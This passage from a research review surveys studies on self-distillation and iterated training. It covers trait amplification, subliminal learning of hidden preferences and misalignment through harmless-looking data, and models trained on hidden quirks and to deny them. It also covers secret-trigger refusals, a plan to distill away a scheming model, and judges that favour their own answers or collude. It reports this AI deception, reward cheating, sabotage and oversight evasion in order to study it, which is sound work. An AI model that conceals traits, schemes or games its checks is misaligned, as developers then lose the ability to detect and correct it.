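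The way the articles were generated may have contributed. Each model continued passages from real articles using deterministic generation, which normally means taking the most likely token at every step. This is an extreme form of sharpening, so it could turn a small preference for right-leaning wording into a large one. The classifier may also have been less reliable in later rounds, because it was trained on human news articles and the generated text became increasingly repetitive.

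Keeping some real articles in the training data limited both the bias and the loss of quality when the first training set was politically balanced. When that set contained only centrist articles, doing so did not stop the bias from growing. Real data therefore can't be relied on to limit a bias unless the data are balanced.

### Learning from what users say next

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, tried to improve models with context-conditioned self-distillation. The teacher's prompt also included the user's next message, which might point out a mistake or ask for a different style. They trained four models on about 14,000 real conversations in which users had reacted to the answers.

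Most of the gains were small. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares the quality of models' answers, Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, but the other three models gained only 0.9 to 2.6 points. All four improved by 0.2 to 1.3 points on an instruction-following test. When the researchers used randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B's gain on AlpacaEval fell from 2.6 points to 1.4. They call these tests measures of alignment, but both cover helpfulness and following instructions, not refusing harmful requests. The results can't show whether refusals weakened, as they did in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments.

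The method had a much larger effect when a simulated user always wanted the same thing. For a user who preferred concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries, a judge preferred the trained model to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% after 200. In another test, the user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, and the model soon changed its style to match.

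When a user's next message had nothing to do with the previous answer, such as "What is 27*4?" after a request for an email, it hardly changed the teacher's probabilities, so the model had almost nothing to learn from it. Small changes from thousands of different messages may mostly cancel, whereas the same cue used at every step could keep pushing the model in one direction. This could explain why "I like Owls" had an effect.

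Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't tell harmless feedback from attempts to manipulate the model, and that repeated interaction could reward answers that break its rules. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' results with simulated users suggest that refusals can weaken even when nobody intends it.

### Carried-over weights and a constant push

Most of these results fit the explanation that a trait grows most when something pushes the model in the same direction every round and each round starts from the previous round's weights, so the pushes add up. The table compares the experiments on both conditions.

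| Experiment | Do weights carry over? | Is there a constant push? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating chat answers or documents | No | None known | Trait usually persists or fades |
| Imitating documents | Yes | None known | No clear amplification |
| Preferring the latest model's answers | No | Yes | Trait mostly stays level |
| Preferring the latest model's answers | Yes | Yes | Trait often grows |
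| Fixed harmless cue, frozen teacher | In the student only | Yes, but only as far as the original teacher | No rise in compliance |
| Fixed harmless cue, moving teacher | Yes | Probably | Large rise in compliance |
| Messages from many users | Yes | Probably not | Small gains in helpfulness |
| Messages from one simulated user | Yes | Yes | Rapid change in style |
| Self-written biographies | Tested both ways | Possibly | Gender gap grows both ways |
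| Self-written political news | Unclear | Probably, from deterministic generation | Right-leaning share grows |

A simple formula shows how the two factors could combine. Let $s_j$ be the strength of a trait after round $j$, $a$ the share of it that survives a round, and $g$ the amount that the push adds:

$$s_{j+1} = a\,s_j + g$$

If $a$ is below 1, the trait approaches $g/(1-a)$, whatever its starting value. With $a = 0.8$ and $g = 5$, a trait that starts at 40 falls towards 25, and one that starts at 10 rises towards 25. With $a = 1$ and the same $g$, the trait gains five points every round, so it goes from 40 to 65 in five rounds. Without a push ($g = 0$), the trait stays at its starting value if $a = 1$ and fades to zero if $a$ is smaller.

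Continual training should keep $a$ close to 1, because the model doesn't have to learn the trait again. After a fresh start, the student has to recover the trait from text and may recover only part of it. The push remains, though, so the trait can still grow for a few rounds before levelling off. This could explain why most of the increase in the gender gap came early in one fresh-start version, and why the trait in the exceptional fresh-start DPO run stopped growing after the second round. A tendency to give longer answers can also be a trait of this kind. In Ren and colleagues' repeated preference training, a judge that favoured long answers would have supplied a constant push.

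This explanation is an after-the-fact inference from studies that used different models, traits and training methods, and some results don't fit it well. In Roe and colleagues' repeats with the original seed model, hopelessness grew in 20 of 30 runs with fresh starts and in 16 of 30 with carried-over weights, although nobody has identified a constant push in either version. The harmless cues did not initially make the models more compliant, so if there is a push in that experiment, it must change as the model changes.

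Researchers could test the explanation by varying both factors in the same model. In each round, the model would write many answers, and a judge would score them for one trait. The model would then train on the half with the highest scores (a constant push), on a random half, or on the highest and lowest halves in alternate rounds, so that the pushes cancel. Researchers would run each of these three methods both with a fresh start every round and with weights carried over from the previous round, using many random seeds. If the explanation is right, the trait should keep growing only with a constant push and carried-over weights. It should level off with a constant push and fresh starts, and show no lasting growth in the other four combinations.

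Such an experiment would also need to control for the total amount of training, because by the last round a continually trained model has taken many more steps than one that has just restarted. In each round, some fresh-start runs should train for as many steps as the continual model has taken in total by that point. If the difference between the two kinds of model then disappeared, the cause would be the amount of training, not the carried-over weights.

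### Implanted traits and ordinary ones

Traits that a model acquires in ordinary training may behave differently from the ones Roe and colleagues implanted. The researchers often used only a few dozen examples and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. When they used a fresh start, each round also began from a model that had never had the trait. This makes the trait more likely to fade, as the iterated-learning theorem predicts for a quirk that the learners' shared prior does not support.

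Restarting from the initial weights can't remove a trait in the same way if those weights already contain it. GPT-2 produced many more right-leaning than left-leaning articles before Wang fine-tuned it, and Qwen2.5-0.5B already had a gender gap of 10.3 points before it saw any of the biographies. These are also the studies in which a bias grew when models imitated text without an added preference or cue. The bias may have grown because it came from ordinary training, but both models were small and each study generated text in its own way, so the comparison can't confirm this.

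Models learn to refuse harmful requests through ordinary training, so we can also see the rise in compliance in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments as a learned trait fading. Pretraining teaches a model to continue almost any kind of text, and safety training then teaches it to refuse some requests. Continual self-distillation may wear away this later training more easily than it creates a new trait.

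We don't know how easily ordinary traits fade or grow in the largest models. Roe and colleagues tested models of up to 70 billion parameters, but with small training sets and only twelve test questions per trait. A more direct test would start with a trait that came from a developer's own training, such as the goblin metaphors that OpenAI traced to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. Researchers could begin each round from weights saved either before or after training with that reward. If fresh starts work by returning to a model without the trait, the metaphors should fade only when each round begins from the earlier weights.

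## Whether traits the outputs do not show are passed on

A developer could try to remove a trait by training a student only on outputs that do not show it. The model would write only about subjects where the trait does not come up, and a filter would delete any answer that reveals it. The student, a copy of the model's earlier weights that never had the trait, would train on the rest. If students copy only visible behaviour, this student should not acquire the trait.

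Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning*, later published in *Nature*, that a student model sometimes picks up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to the trait. This effect, called subliminal learning, happens mostly when both models start from the same or closely related weights.

### A preference hidden in number lists

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the main experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. They gave the teacher an instruction to love a particular animal, such as the wolf, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. To create the student, they fine-tuned the original model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction. They then asked the student 50 questions, such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.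 With a standard opening prompt that called the student Qwen in both training and testing, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%.

The effect was sensitive to the prompt and the training method. When the researchers tested the same student without the opening prompt, it mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time. When they trained and tested a student with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, the share reached 97.9%. Nief and colleagues trained a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter), and the preference disappeared when they trained the whole model instead. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, later produced the effect while training all the weights of a smaller model, so adapters are not essential.

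### Why the starting weights matter

A model with two weights, $u$ and $v$, shows how training on numbers can pass on a preference. Its score for wolves is $u$, its score for a certain number is $u+v$, and both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to prefer wolves raises $u$ to 1, which also raises its number score to 1. The student also starts with both weights at 0 and is trained only to match the teacher's number score. Gradient descent raises $u$ and $v$ equally, because both affect that score by the same amount, and stops when each is 0.5. The student's wolf score is now half the teacher's, although it was never trained on wolves. A student whose number score depended on $v$ and a third weight could match the teacher's number score without changing $u$.

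The same argument works for any network if the changes are small. Suppose the teacher and student share a starting point and the teacher has moved away from it by $\Delta$. For a given input, let the matrix $J$ describe how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One gradient step that reduces the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, moves the student by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$. To see whether this step points towards the teacher, we multiply it by the teacher's own move:

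$$\Delta^\top\big(\eta\, J^\top J\,\Delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiments to seven new tasks and found subliminal learning there too.

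The guarantee does not hold if the student and teacher start from different weights. The student's outputs then differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides the trait, and its $J$ connects weights to outputs differently. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), a student can recover the same bias from a shift in the teacher's outputs only if it shares the structures that turned the bias into that shift.

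The theorem covers one small step, whereas training takes many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the effect lasts over many steps. They used a small image network with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started with the same weights as the teacher and learned only to match its three extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it recognised 55% of real digits.

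The student's updates had an average cosine similarity of only 0.0075 with the direction for learning digits, but they pointed slightly in that direction in 78% of steps. When the researchers removed that component from each update, the student matched the extra outputs just as well, but its digit accuracy was 10%, which is chance.

In language models, the trait seems to be passed on as a single direction in the model's internal activations. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, 2026) measured how an instruction to love an animal shifted the teacher's activations, and found that students trained on the teacher's numbers developed a similar shift. When they cancelled the shift in the teacher while it wrote the numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference. They also found that one model's shift did not help predict another model's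 numbers, which explains why transfer between models is weak.

### How closely related the models must be

Tang and colleagues measured how much the starting weights matter, using 160-million-parameter Pythia models all pretrained on the same text. Some pairs of models shared their initial random weights, some shared the order of the training data, and some shared neither. Students trained on number lists from a teacher with an animal preference, and control students trained on number lists from a teacher without one. The table gives the share of students whose preference was stronger than every control's, and the median gain among those students.

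| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same pretrained model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

A trait can therefore transfer even when the teacher and student do not start from the same model. One student in the last row gained 61 points, although the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language.

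The link between particular numbers and animals seems to arise largely by chance in each training run. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed models' favourite animals without a teacher by training them on random numbers and leaving selected numbers out of the loss. The numbers that worked best differed even between models trained with the same recipe but different seeds.

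The starting weights mattered less when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities. In Tang and colleagues' on-policy experiments with ordinary text, students built from the same model as the teacher had no consistent advantage. But a trait absent from the text can still show in the probabilities, because a teacher with a preference for bears may give "bear" a higher probability even where the student writes something else. When the researchers used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and excluded animal names, much less of the preference passed between copies of the same model, and almost none passed from the 160-million-parameter model to a larger one.

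*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) points out that self-distillation usually meets the condition that teacher and student share a starting point. This adds little risk when the student continues training from the teacher's weights, since it already has the teacher's traits. The risk is greater when the student restarts from weights saved before a trait appeared. Those weights are closely related to the teacher's, so training on the teacher's harmless-looking outputs can bring the trait back.

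### Misalignment in harmless text

Harmful behaviour can pass to a student in the same way as an animal preference. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to give harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice, and used it as a teacher. The students started from the original model and trained on harmless prompts. When the teacher wrote the answers to the general prompts, another model filtered out any that looked misaligned. The original model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of the test questions, and the teachers did so for 83.3%. The table shows the rates for the students.

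| What the student learned from | General prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Its own text, scored by the teacher | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| The teacher's text and full probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The general prompts included requests for advice, so some slightly bad answers may have passed the filter. This is less likely with mathematics problems, but the students still became several times more misaligned than the original model. Even when the text was reference solutions to the problems and the teacher supplied only its probabilities, the misalignment rate was 21.8%. Aligned teachers also brought misaligned students almost back to the original model's level with all three methods.

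More complicated traits can also pass to students. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) used 14 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a hidden quirk that it had learned to deny, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The students learned from these models' answers to ordinary chat requests. Under direct questioning, the teachers revealed their quirks in 22% of answers, while students that started from the original Llama-3.3-70B did so in 65%. The figure was 63% for students that shared only the pretrained base with their teachers. It was 18% for Llama-3.1-8B students, although that model is also much smaller.

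Removing visible examples of the quirks from the training text did not significantly change the confession rates, so those examples can't explain most of the confessions. One teacher's quirk was to become more peppy as a conversation went on, which can't appear in a single answer, yet its students described the quirk in more than 80% of their answers. The students evidently learned about the quirks more readily than they learned to deny them. A confession shows that a student can describe the quirk, but not that it acts on it.

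Transfer also depends on the trait and on the data. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) studied teachers that refused requests whenever a secret trigger appeared. Students trained on sampled text inherited little of this behaviour, while students trained on the teacher's probabilities could inherit much more. Repeating a smaller set of answers can also reduce transfer. In a separate test, Prasanna and colleagues found that an animal preference did pass from a Qwen teacher to a Llama student. The student's final preference for the animal was 34% when it trained on 16,000 answers once each, but 2% when it trained on 1,000 answers sixteen times each. It learned as much mathematics either way. They suspect that a student that sees the same answers repeatedly memorises their wording instead of picking up the hidden signal.

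Egan and colleagues propose a way to remove a trait without knowing what it is. They fine-tune the same model separately on several kinds of data from one teacher, then look for the weight change that is most consistent across the fine-tuned models. Skills should vary with the data, whereas a hidden trait should appear every time. Removing that change suppressed animal preferences with almost no loss of performance on the tasks. The method probably would not work for a trait that the tasks require, because the trait and the skill would then vary together.

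### What fresh weights leave behind

Distillation is most likely to leave behind traits the outputs do not show when the student starts from random weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied unlearning, which means training a model to lose an ability. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained two students to match the English-only model's outputs in both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

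Both students matched the teacher's outputs almost perfectly. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, the formerly bilingual student relearned it quickly, while the other student took about as long as the model that had never seen Korean. Similarly, a model that had kept addition and subtraction quickly relearned multiplication and division. Training a student to copy a model that lacks an ability can therefore hide the student's ability without removing it, because much of what the ability requires remains in the student's weights.

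A developer usually has no such clean model to copy, so Lee and colleagues also suppressed the ability with standard unlearning methods and distilled the resulting models into students with random weights. These students relearned the ability much more slowly than their teachers did. In the multi-view theory, starting from new random weights gives a student features its teacher lacks. Here it also keeps the student from inheriting abilities its teacher no longer shows.

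The drawback is that the student has to learn everything else again. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues damaged the old weights instead of discarding them:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to erase. A larger $\alpha$ made the ability harder to recover but required more training to repair the rest of the model. At its strongest, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. On Gemma-2-2B, where the aim was to remove knowledge useful for building weapons, it slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88%. The researchers suspect they trained too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

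### Distilling a misaligned model into an earlier one

In Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) considers whether the same approach could remove misalignment. Developers who suspect a powerful model of serious misalignment would have it carry out useful tasks, then train a weaker model on the transcripts. In the central case, the powerful model learned its most important skills through reinforcement learning, and the weaker model is the base model from before that stage.

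The plan assumes that the base model is not seriously misaligned, which Greenblatt considers reasonable for base models not much more powerful than those of 2025. It also assumes that the student can recover the skills at an acceptable cost. Distilling the skills a model learned through reinforcement learning is far cheaper than repeating that training, but Greenblatt is less sure how much distillation would save on pretraining.

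The central premise is that developers can choose cleaner data the second time. Suppose a model could learn a skill only on tasks where it often cheated to earn its reward, and this taught it to scheme, meaning to work secretly against its developers. Once the model has the skill, the developers can have it work on other tasks, train it not to cheat there, and filter out any cheating that remains. The student is then trained on outputs that show the skill without the cheating. Because this method changes the training data and not just the random seed, it could remove even a misconception that every run of the original training would have produced.

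The last premise is that the misalignment will not return by another route, and Greenblatt describes three ways it might. Some transcripts may contain sabotage or cheating too subtle for the filter to catch, possibly planted on purpose. Even if the transcripts are all harmless, they may contain enough information about the original model for training to rebuild the same internal structure. Or training may favour scheming in any model that is capable enough and appears to perform well, in which case cleaner data would not help.

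Subliminal learning is evidence that harmless transcripts can pass on traits they do not show. This is most likely when the student is the teacher's own base model, which is also the cheapest version of the plan. Askin and colleagues' student models became misaligned under almost these conditions, despite the filter. Starting the student from random weights would reduce the risk, but the developers would have to pay for much of pretraining again. An unrelated, weaker model is a compromise because it already has general knowledge but shares less of the teacher's structure.

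Greenblatt also hopes, more speculatively, that a student that imitates a schemer might behave more like a random draw from many possible schemers, some of them easy to catch, than like a single agent with a consistent plan. Overall, Greenblatt rates such techniques as "mildly to moderately promising". Prasanna and colleagues could test only parts of the idea, with planted quirks and animal preferences, because no available test model reliably uses strategy to evade safety audits.

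The table shows what the experiments lead us to expect in each case.

| | Student starts from the same or closely related weights | Student starts from random or unrelated weights |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs show the trait | The student usually learns it, though it may fade in later rounds | The student can still learn it from the outputs |
| The outputs do not show the trait, and the starting weights lack it | The student can acquire it through subliminal learning | The student mostly does not acquire it, though simple preferences sometimes pass |
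| The outputs do not show the trait, but the starting weights contain it | The trait can remain hidden and return with a little training | Random weights cannot contain it, but an unrelated model may have it already |

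## Whether a model can correct itself without an outside check

Greenblatt's plan for removing misalignment depends on developers to choose cleaner data and filter out cheating. Leaving this work to the model would take less human effort. The model would review its own answers, pick the better ones and train on those, without labels, tests or human ratings. A simple argument from information theory suggests that such a loop can't teach the model anything, but there is a good reply to that argument.

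### The information argument

A student that sees only its teacher's outputs can learn about the world only what those outputs reveal. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, make this precise with a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let $X$ stand for the facts that determine which answers are right, $Z_t$ for the model's weights after round $t$, and $D_t$ for the text it then writes. The text depends on the facts only through the weights, and the next weights depend on the facts only through the text:

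$$X \to Z_t \to D_t \to Z_{t+1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits one quantity reveals about another. Random sampling doesn't help, because the draws are unrelated to the facts.

Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, half of which are true, and is right 80% of the time on both the true and the false ones. Each of its answers then gives 0.28 bits of information about the correct answer. A student that copies these answers but miscopies a random 5% of them is right 77% of the time, and each of its answers gives 0.22 bits.

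But a model can become more accurate without gaining information. One that gets 80% of these questions wrong carries just as much information about the answers as one that gets 80% right, because anyone who knew this could reverse its answers. So the inequality allows accuracy to rise in a closed loop, and only rules out learning facts that the weights hold no information about.

### Knowledge a model has but does not use

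Suppose a model gives 398 for 17 × 24 when it answers immediately, but 408 when it works through the steps. The right answer follows from arithmetic the model can already do, so training a student to give 408 immediately improves it without adding any information about the world.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a theory of epiplexity, the information that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, and shows that computation can create information in this sense. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) finds that processing such as removing noise from a photograph can help real image classifiers, even though it adds no information to the photograph. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that more computation can give a model better access to the information in its inputs,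 but that only observation, intervention or independent verification can add to that information.

A model can correct some of its errors without an outside check, but not others. If its training data always gives the wrong date for a battle, and nothing else it has learned conflicts with that date, further reasoning will not correct the error. If it has also learned that the winning general died a year before that date, comparing the two claims exposes a conflict, and further reasoning may show which one is wrong. Longer reasoning, critique and comparing answers (as in majority voting) can therefore correct slips, faulty calculations and any error that conflicts with the rest of what the model has learned.

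A model may be able to correct a misconception without an outside check, yet need one to correct an idiosyncratic error. Every training run might produce the same faulty shortcut in arithmetic, which makes it a misconception, but each model could correct it by working through the steps. If one run fails to learn a rare fact that other runs learn, the error is idiosyncratic, but the model can't recover the fact by thinking.

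Some methods train a model almost entirely on its own output. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), the model starts from short topic descriptions, writes its own problems and solutions, filters them itself, and learns from them by context-conditioned self-distillation. Because the model wrote the solution in the teacher's prompt, that solution can't add outside knowledge.

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 rounds of R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base. In this method, a questioner earns the most reward for problems on which about half of a solver's answers agree, and the solver's most common answer serves as the label. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked in round 4, levelled off, and declined from round 9. The researchers also fitted a small language model to each round's text and measured how much worse it predicted the next round's text. By round 3 the difference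 was about zero, so the loop had stopped producing new material shortly before accuracy stopped rising. The measure only tracks novelty, so text that was new but false would also score well.

### Critique, revise, retrain

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to have a model correct its own behaviour. The researchers started with a model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not harmless, and gave it requests designed to provoke harmful answers. The model critiqued each answer against a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, then rewrote the answer. It did this four times per request. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

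In a second stage, the new model wrote pairs of answers, and a language model chose the less harmful answer in each pair according to a principle. A preference model trained on these choices supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

The first stage is a form of context-conditioned self-distillation, in which the student learns to answer as if it had the principles and critiques in its context. It works on the kind of error described in the reply, where a model can recognise a harmful answer but gives it anyway.

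With this method, harmlessness scores rose with every revision, but helpfulness scores fell. Human raters found the final models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human judgements of harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and skipping them made almost no difference with large models. Models trained too long became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

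People still supplied the principles, the worked examples, 42,496 of the harmful requests and 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness. Li and colleagues therefore count a fixed constitution as an outside signal. It specifies which of the many standards the model has read about it should apply. But if the model is mistaken about what counts as harmful, it will carry that mistake into how it applies the principle.

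A developer could train a model's character in much the same way. The model would either write at length about what honesty or curiosity requires of it, or answer a question in several ways and rank the answers by how well they fit a described character. A student would then train on the reflections or the top-ranked answers. People again supply the description of the character, but the model interprets it in each case.

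### When the model awards the marks

A self-rewarding model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them itself, and trains on the best. Xu, Zhu and colleagues tested the selection step in *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), using translations from Yoruba to English. They measured self-bias, which is how far a model's score for its own translation exceeded the true quality on a 25-point scale. When the models chose the best of 32 translations instead of writing only one, self-bias rose from 8.75 to 20.9 for Llama-2-7B, from 12.4 to 18.5 for Mixtral and from 14.8 to 18.5 for DeepSeek-MoE.

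Some of this would happen with any imperfect judge, because the top-scoring answer is usually both better than average and overrated. Suppose the answers' true quality and the judge's errors both vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point. The winner among 32 answers then scores about 2.9 points above average but is only about 1.5 points better. Training on it still helps, unless the judge's errors come mostly from a fixed bias, such as overrating fluent sentences, since every round then pushes the model further towards that bias.

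Xu and colleagues saw signs of this preference when models refined their translations for ten rounds, keeping a revision only if they scored it higher. The models' scores kept rising, but a human rater found no measurable improvement. Self-bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6 for GPT-4, from 9.62 to 17.6 for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5. The translations did become more fluent. The experiment changed only the models' text, not their weights, so it doesn't show what training on the results would do.

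A self-trained judge can also become increasingly strict. Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a judge on its own verdicts about the same set of responses. The judge had to infer from a conversation what the user wanted and check whether a response complied. It accepted fewer responses in every round and eventually rejected nearly all of them, although each round's criticisms looked plausible.

### Do models favour their own writing?

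In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to compare summaries of news articles without naming the writers. The models favoured their own summaries over those by people and by other models. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own text better, the models' preference for it grew in proportion. This suggests that recognition causes the preference, though the researchers don't regard it as proof.

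*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) later found a large flaw in how most studies measured this preference. A judge that can't solve a problem may choose its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell which answer is right. To control for this, the study replaced the judge's bad answer with another model's equally bad answer and checked whether the judge still chose it. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this control. For GPT-4's summaries, the preference disappeared. Some larger models kept a clear preference, such as Qwen2.5-72B on exam questions, where it fell from 62% to 19%.

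Even a capable judge can favour its own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers of roughly equal quality. Several of the most advanced models could reliably tell good answers from bad but clearly favoured their own.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that all eight of the newer models it tested favoured their own answers. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being shown which model wrote each one. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing the models' names reduced the gap slightly, so the models probably respond to style or content rather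 than to the name. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the other seven models' rankings may sometimes have been wrong.

In self-distillation, if a model chooses only among its own answers, a general bonus for its own writing cancels out because every candidate gets it. The bonus matters when the model's text competes with something else, such as a human correction. In a closed loop, the greater danger is the error that Roytburg and colleagues subtracted, where a judge passes a wrong answer because it can't tell that it's wrong. This reinforces the mistake just as surely as favouritism does.

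### Can reflection improve values?

The case that a model can correct its own values has three premises: its considered judgements are better than its quick ones, distilling the considered judgements makes the quick ones agree with them, and repeating this leads to a stable and better set of values.

Bai and colleagues found that large models were better at identifying the more helpful, honest or harmless of two answers when they reasoned step by step. But reasoning also made the models overconfident, pushing their probabilities so close to 0% or 100% that the researchers had to limit them to between 40% and 60% to get good results. Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning reduced models' preference for their own answers in some cases and increased it in others, notably in Qwen models.

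The experiments on political opinions raise a deeper doubt about whether reflection can correct a model. Reasoning made models exaggerate their training data less, but Liu and colleagues found that the models' agreement with a group still rose roughly in line with that group's share of the data. If the mixture was unfair to begin with, reflection made the models reproduce it more accurately. The best reply is that considered judgements only need to be better than quick ones more often than not. That is plausible when the quick judgement ignores something the model already accepts, such as that someone asking which cleaning products produce toxic gas may want to avoid making it.

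The second premise is the most secure, since training a model to give chosen answers usually works. But the student may learn to sound careful without thinking carefully, as the overtrained constitutional models did with their stock phrases. It may also apply the lesson unevenly. Liu and colleagues' models shifted less on opinion questions that the training data did not cover than on those it did, though in the same direction. And a model's quick judgement is sometimes better than its considered one, for example when it rejects a clever argument for doing something cruel, and distillation would remove that resistance. A developer could respond by distilling only judgements that hold up when the model argues the other side, and by testing the student on new cases.

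The third premise is the weakest. Suppose a model's quick and considered judgements differ in 20 cases out of 100, and the considered one is better in 15 of them. Distilling the considered judgements into the quick ones improves 15 cases and worsens 5. The two then agree, so a second round gains nothing unless the better quick judgements also improve the model's reflection. They might, since reflection is built from many small judgements, but the 5 new errors could carry into later reflections in the same way.

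Consistency also does not determine a single set of values. For example, the beliefs that lying is always wrong, that surprise parties are fine, and that organising a surprise party requires lying are inconsistent. Giving up any one of them would make the other two consistent, so consistency alone cannot determine which one should go. Philosophers call the state in which principles and judgements about cases fit together "reflective equilibrium", and different starting points may lead to different equilibria.

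A consistent set of values can also be wrong. A code of honour can require revenge for every insult without contradicting itself. Li and colleagues' severe judge was approaching a perfectly stable standard when it rejected nearly everything. *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) argues that internal coherence is not always a reliable sign of external validity, and that having a second model check the first may not help because the two can begin to cooperate tacitly.

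The stability of a model's answers is also a poor sign that they are right. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the models with the most one-sided values were the hardest to change. One intervention flipped 58% of answers in models that had been neutral throughout training, but only 2% in models trained towards Republican majority answers at both stages.

The strongest defence of the third premise is that people have no answer key for values either, yet moral reform has often worked by appealing to principles that its opponents already professed, as when abolitionists quoted declarations of equality to slaveholders. Those arguments appear in the human writing that models are trained on. This defence repeats the reply about unused knowledge and has the same limit. Reflection can correct a value that conflicts with the model's other values, but it will tend to entrench one that the others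 support. People also meet others who disagree with them and who suffer from their mistakes, while a model reflecting alone does not.

Some philosophers would answer that values are whatever ideal reflection endorses, so its result can't be wrong. But then it matters a great deal whose reflection it is, and the argument gives no reason to choose that of a particular company's model.

### What an outside check adds

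With an outside signal $S$, Li and colleagues' limit becomes

$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S \mid Z_t)$$

The last term is the information the signal provides about the facts beyond what the weights already contain. Human reviewers and real data can clearly add such information. A proof checker only computes, so strictly speaking it adds no facts about the world, but it computes reliably and does not share the model's mistakes.

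The usual method is to sample many answers, keep those the check accepts, and train on them. If the check accepts a share $s$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones, a student that copies the accepted answers perfectly has

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{s}{f}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the old chance of a right answer. With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, a model that is right 20% of the time rises to 69% after one round and 95% after two. It doesn't matter that the wrong answer was the most common one, so this can correct a misconception that voting would reinforce. But if the model never produces the right answer, the check has nothing to accept.

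The clearest successes are in mathematics and programming. Li and colleagues cite systems that searched for proofs, kept only those a checker accepted, and by 2024 had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also cite program-writing systems that learn from tests, and searches that found new algorithms along with proofs of their guarantees.

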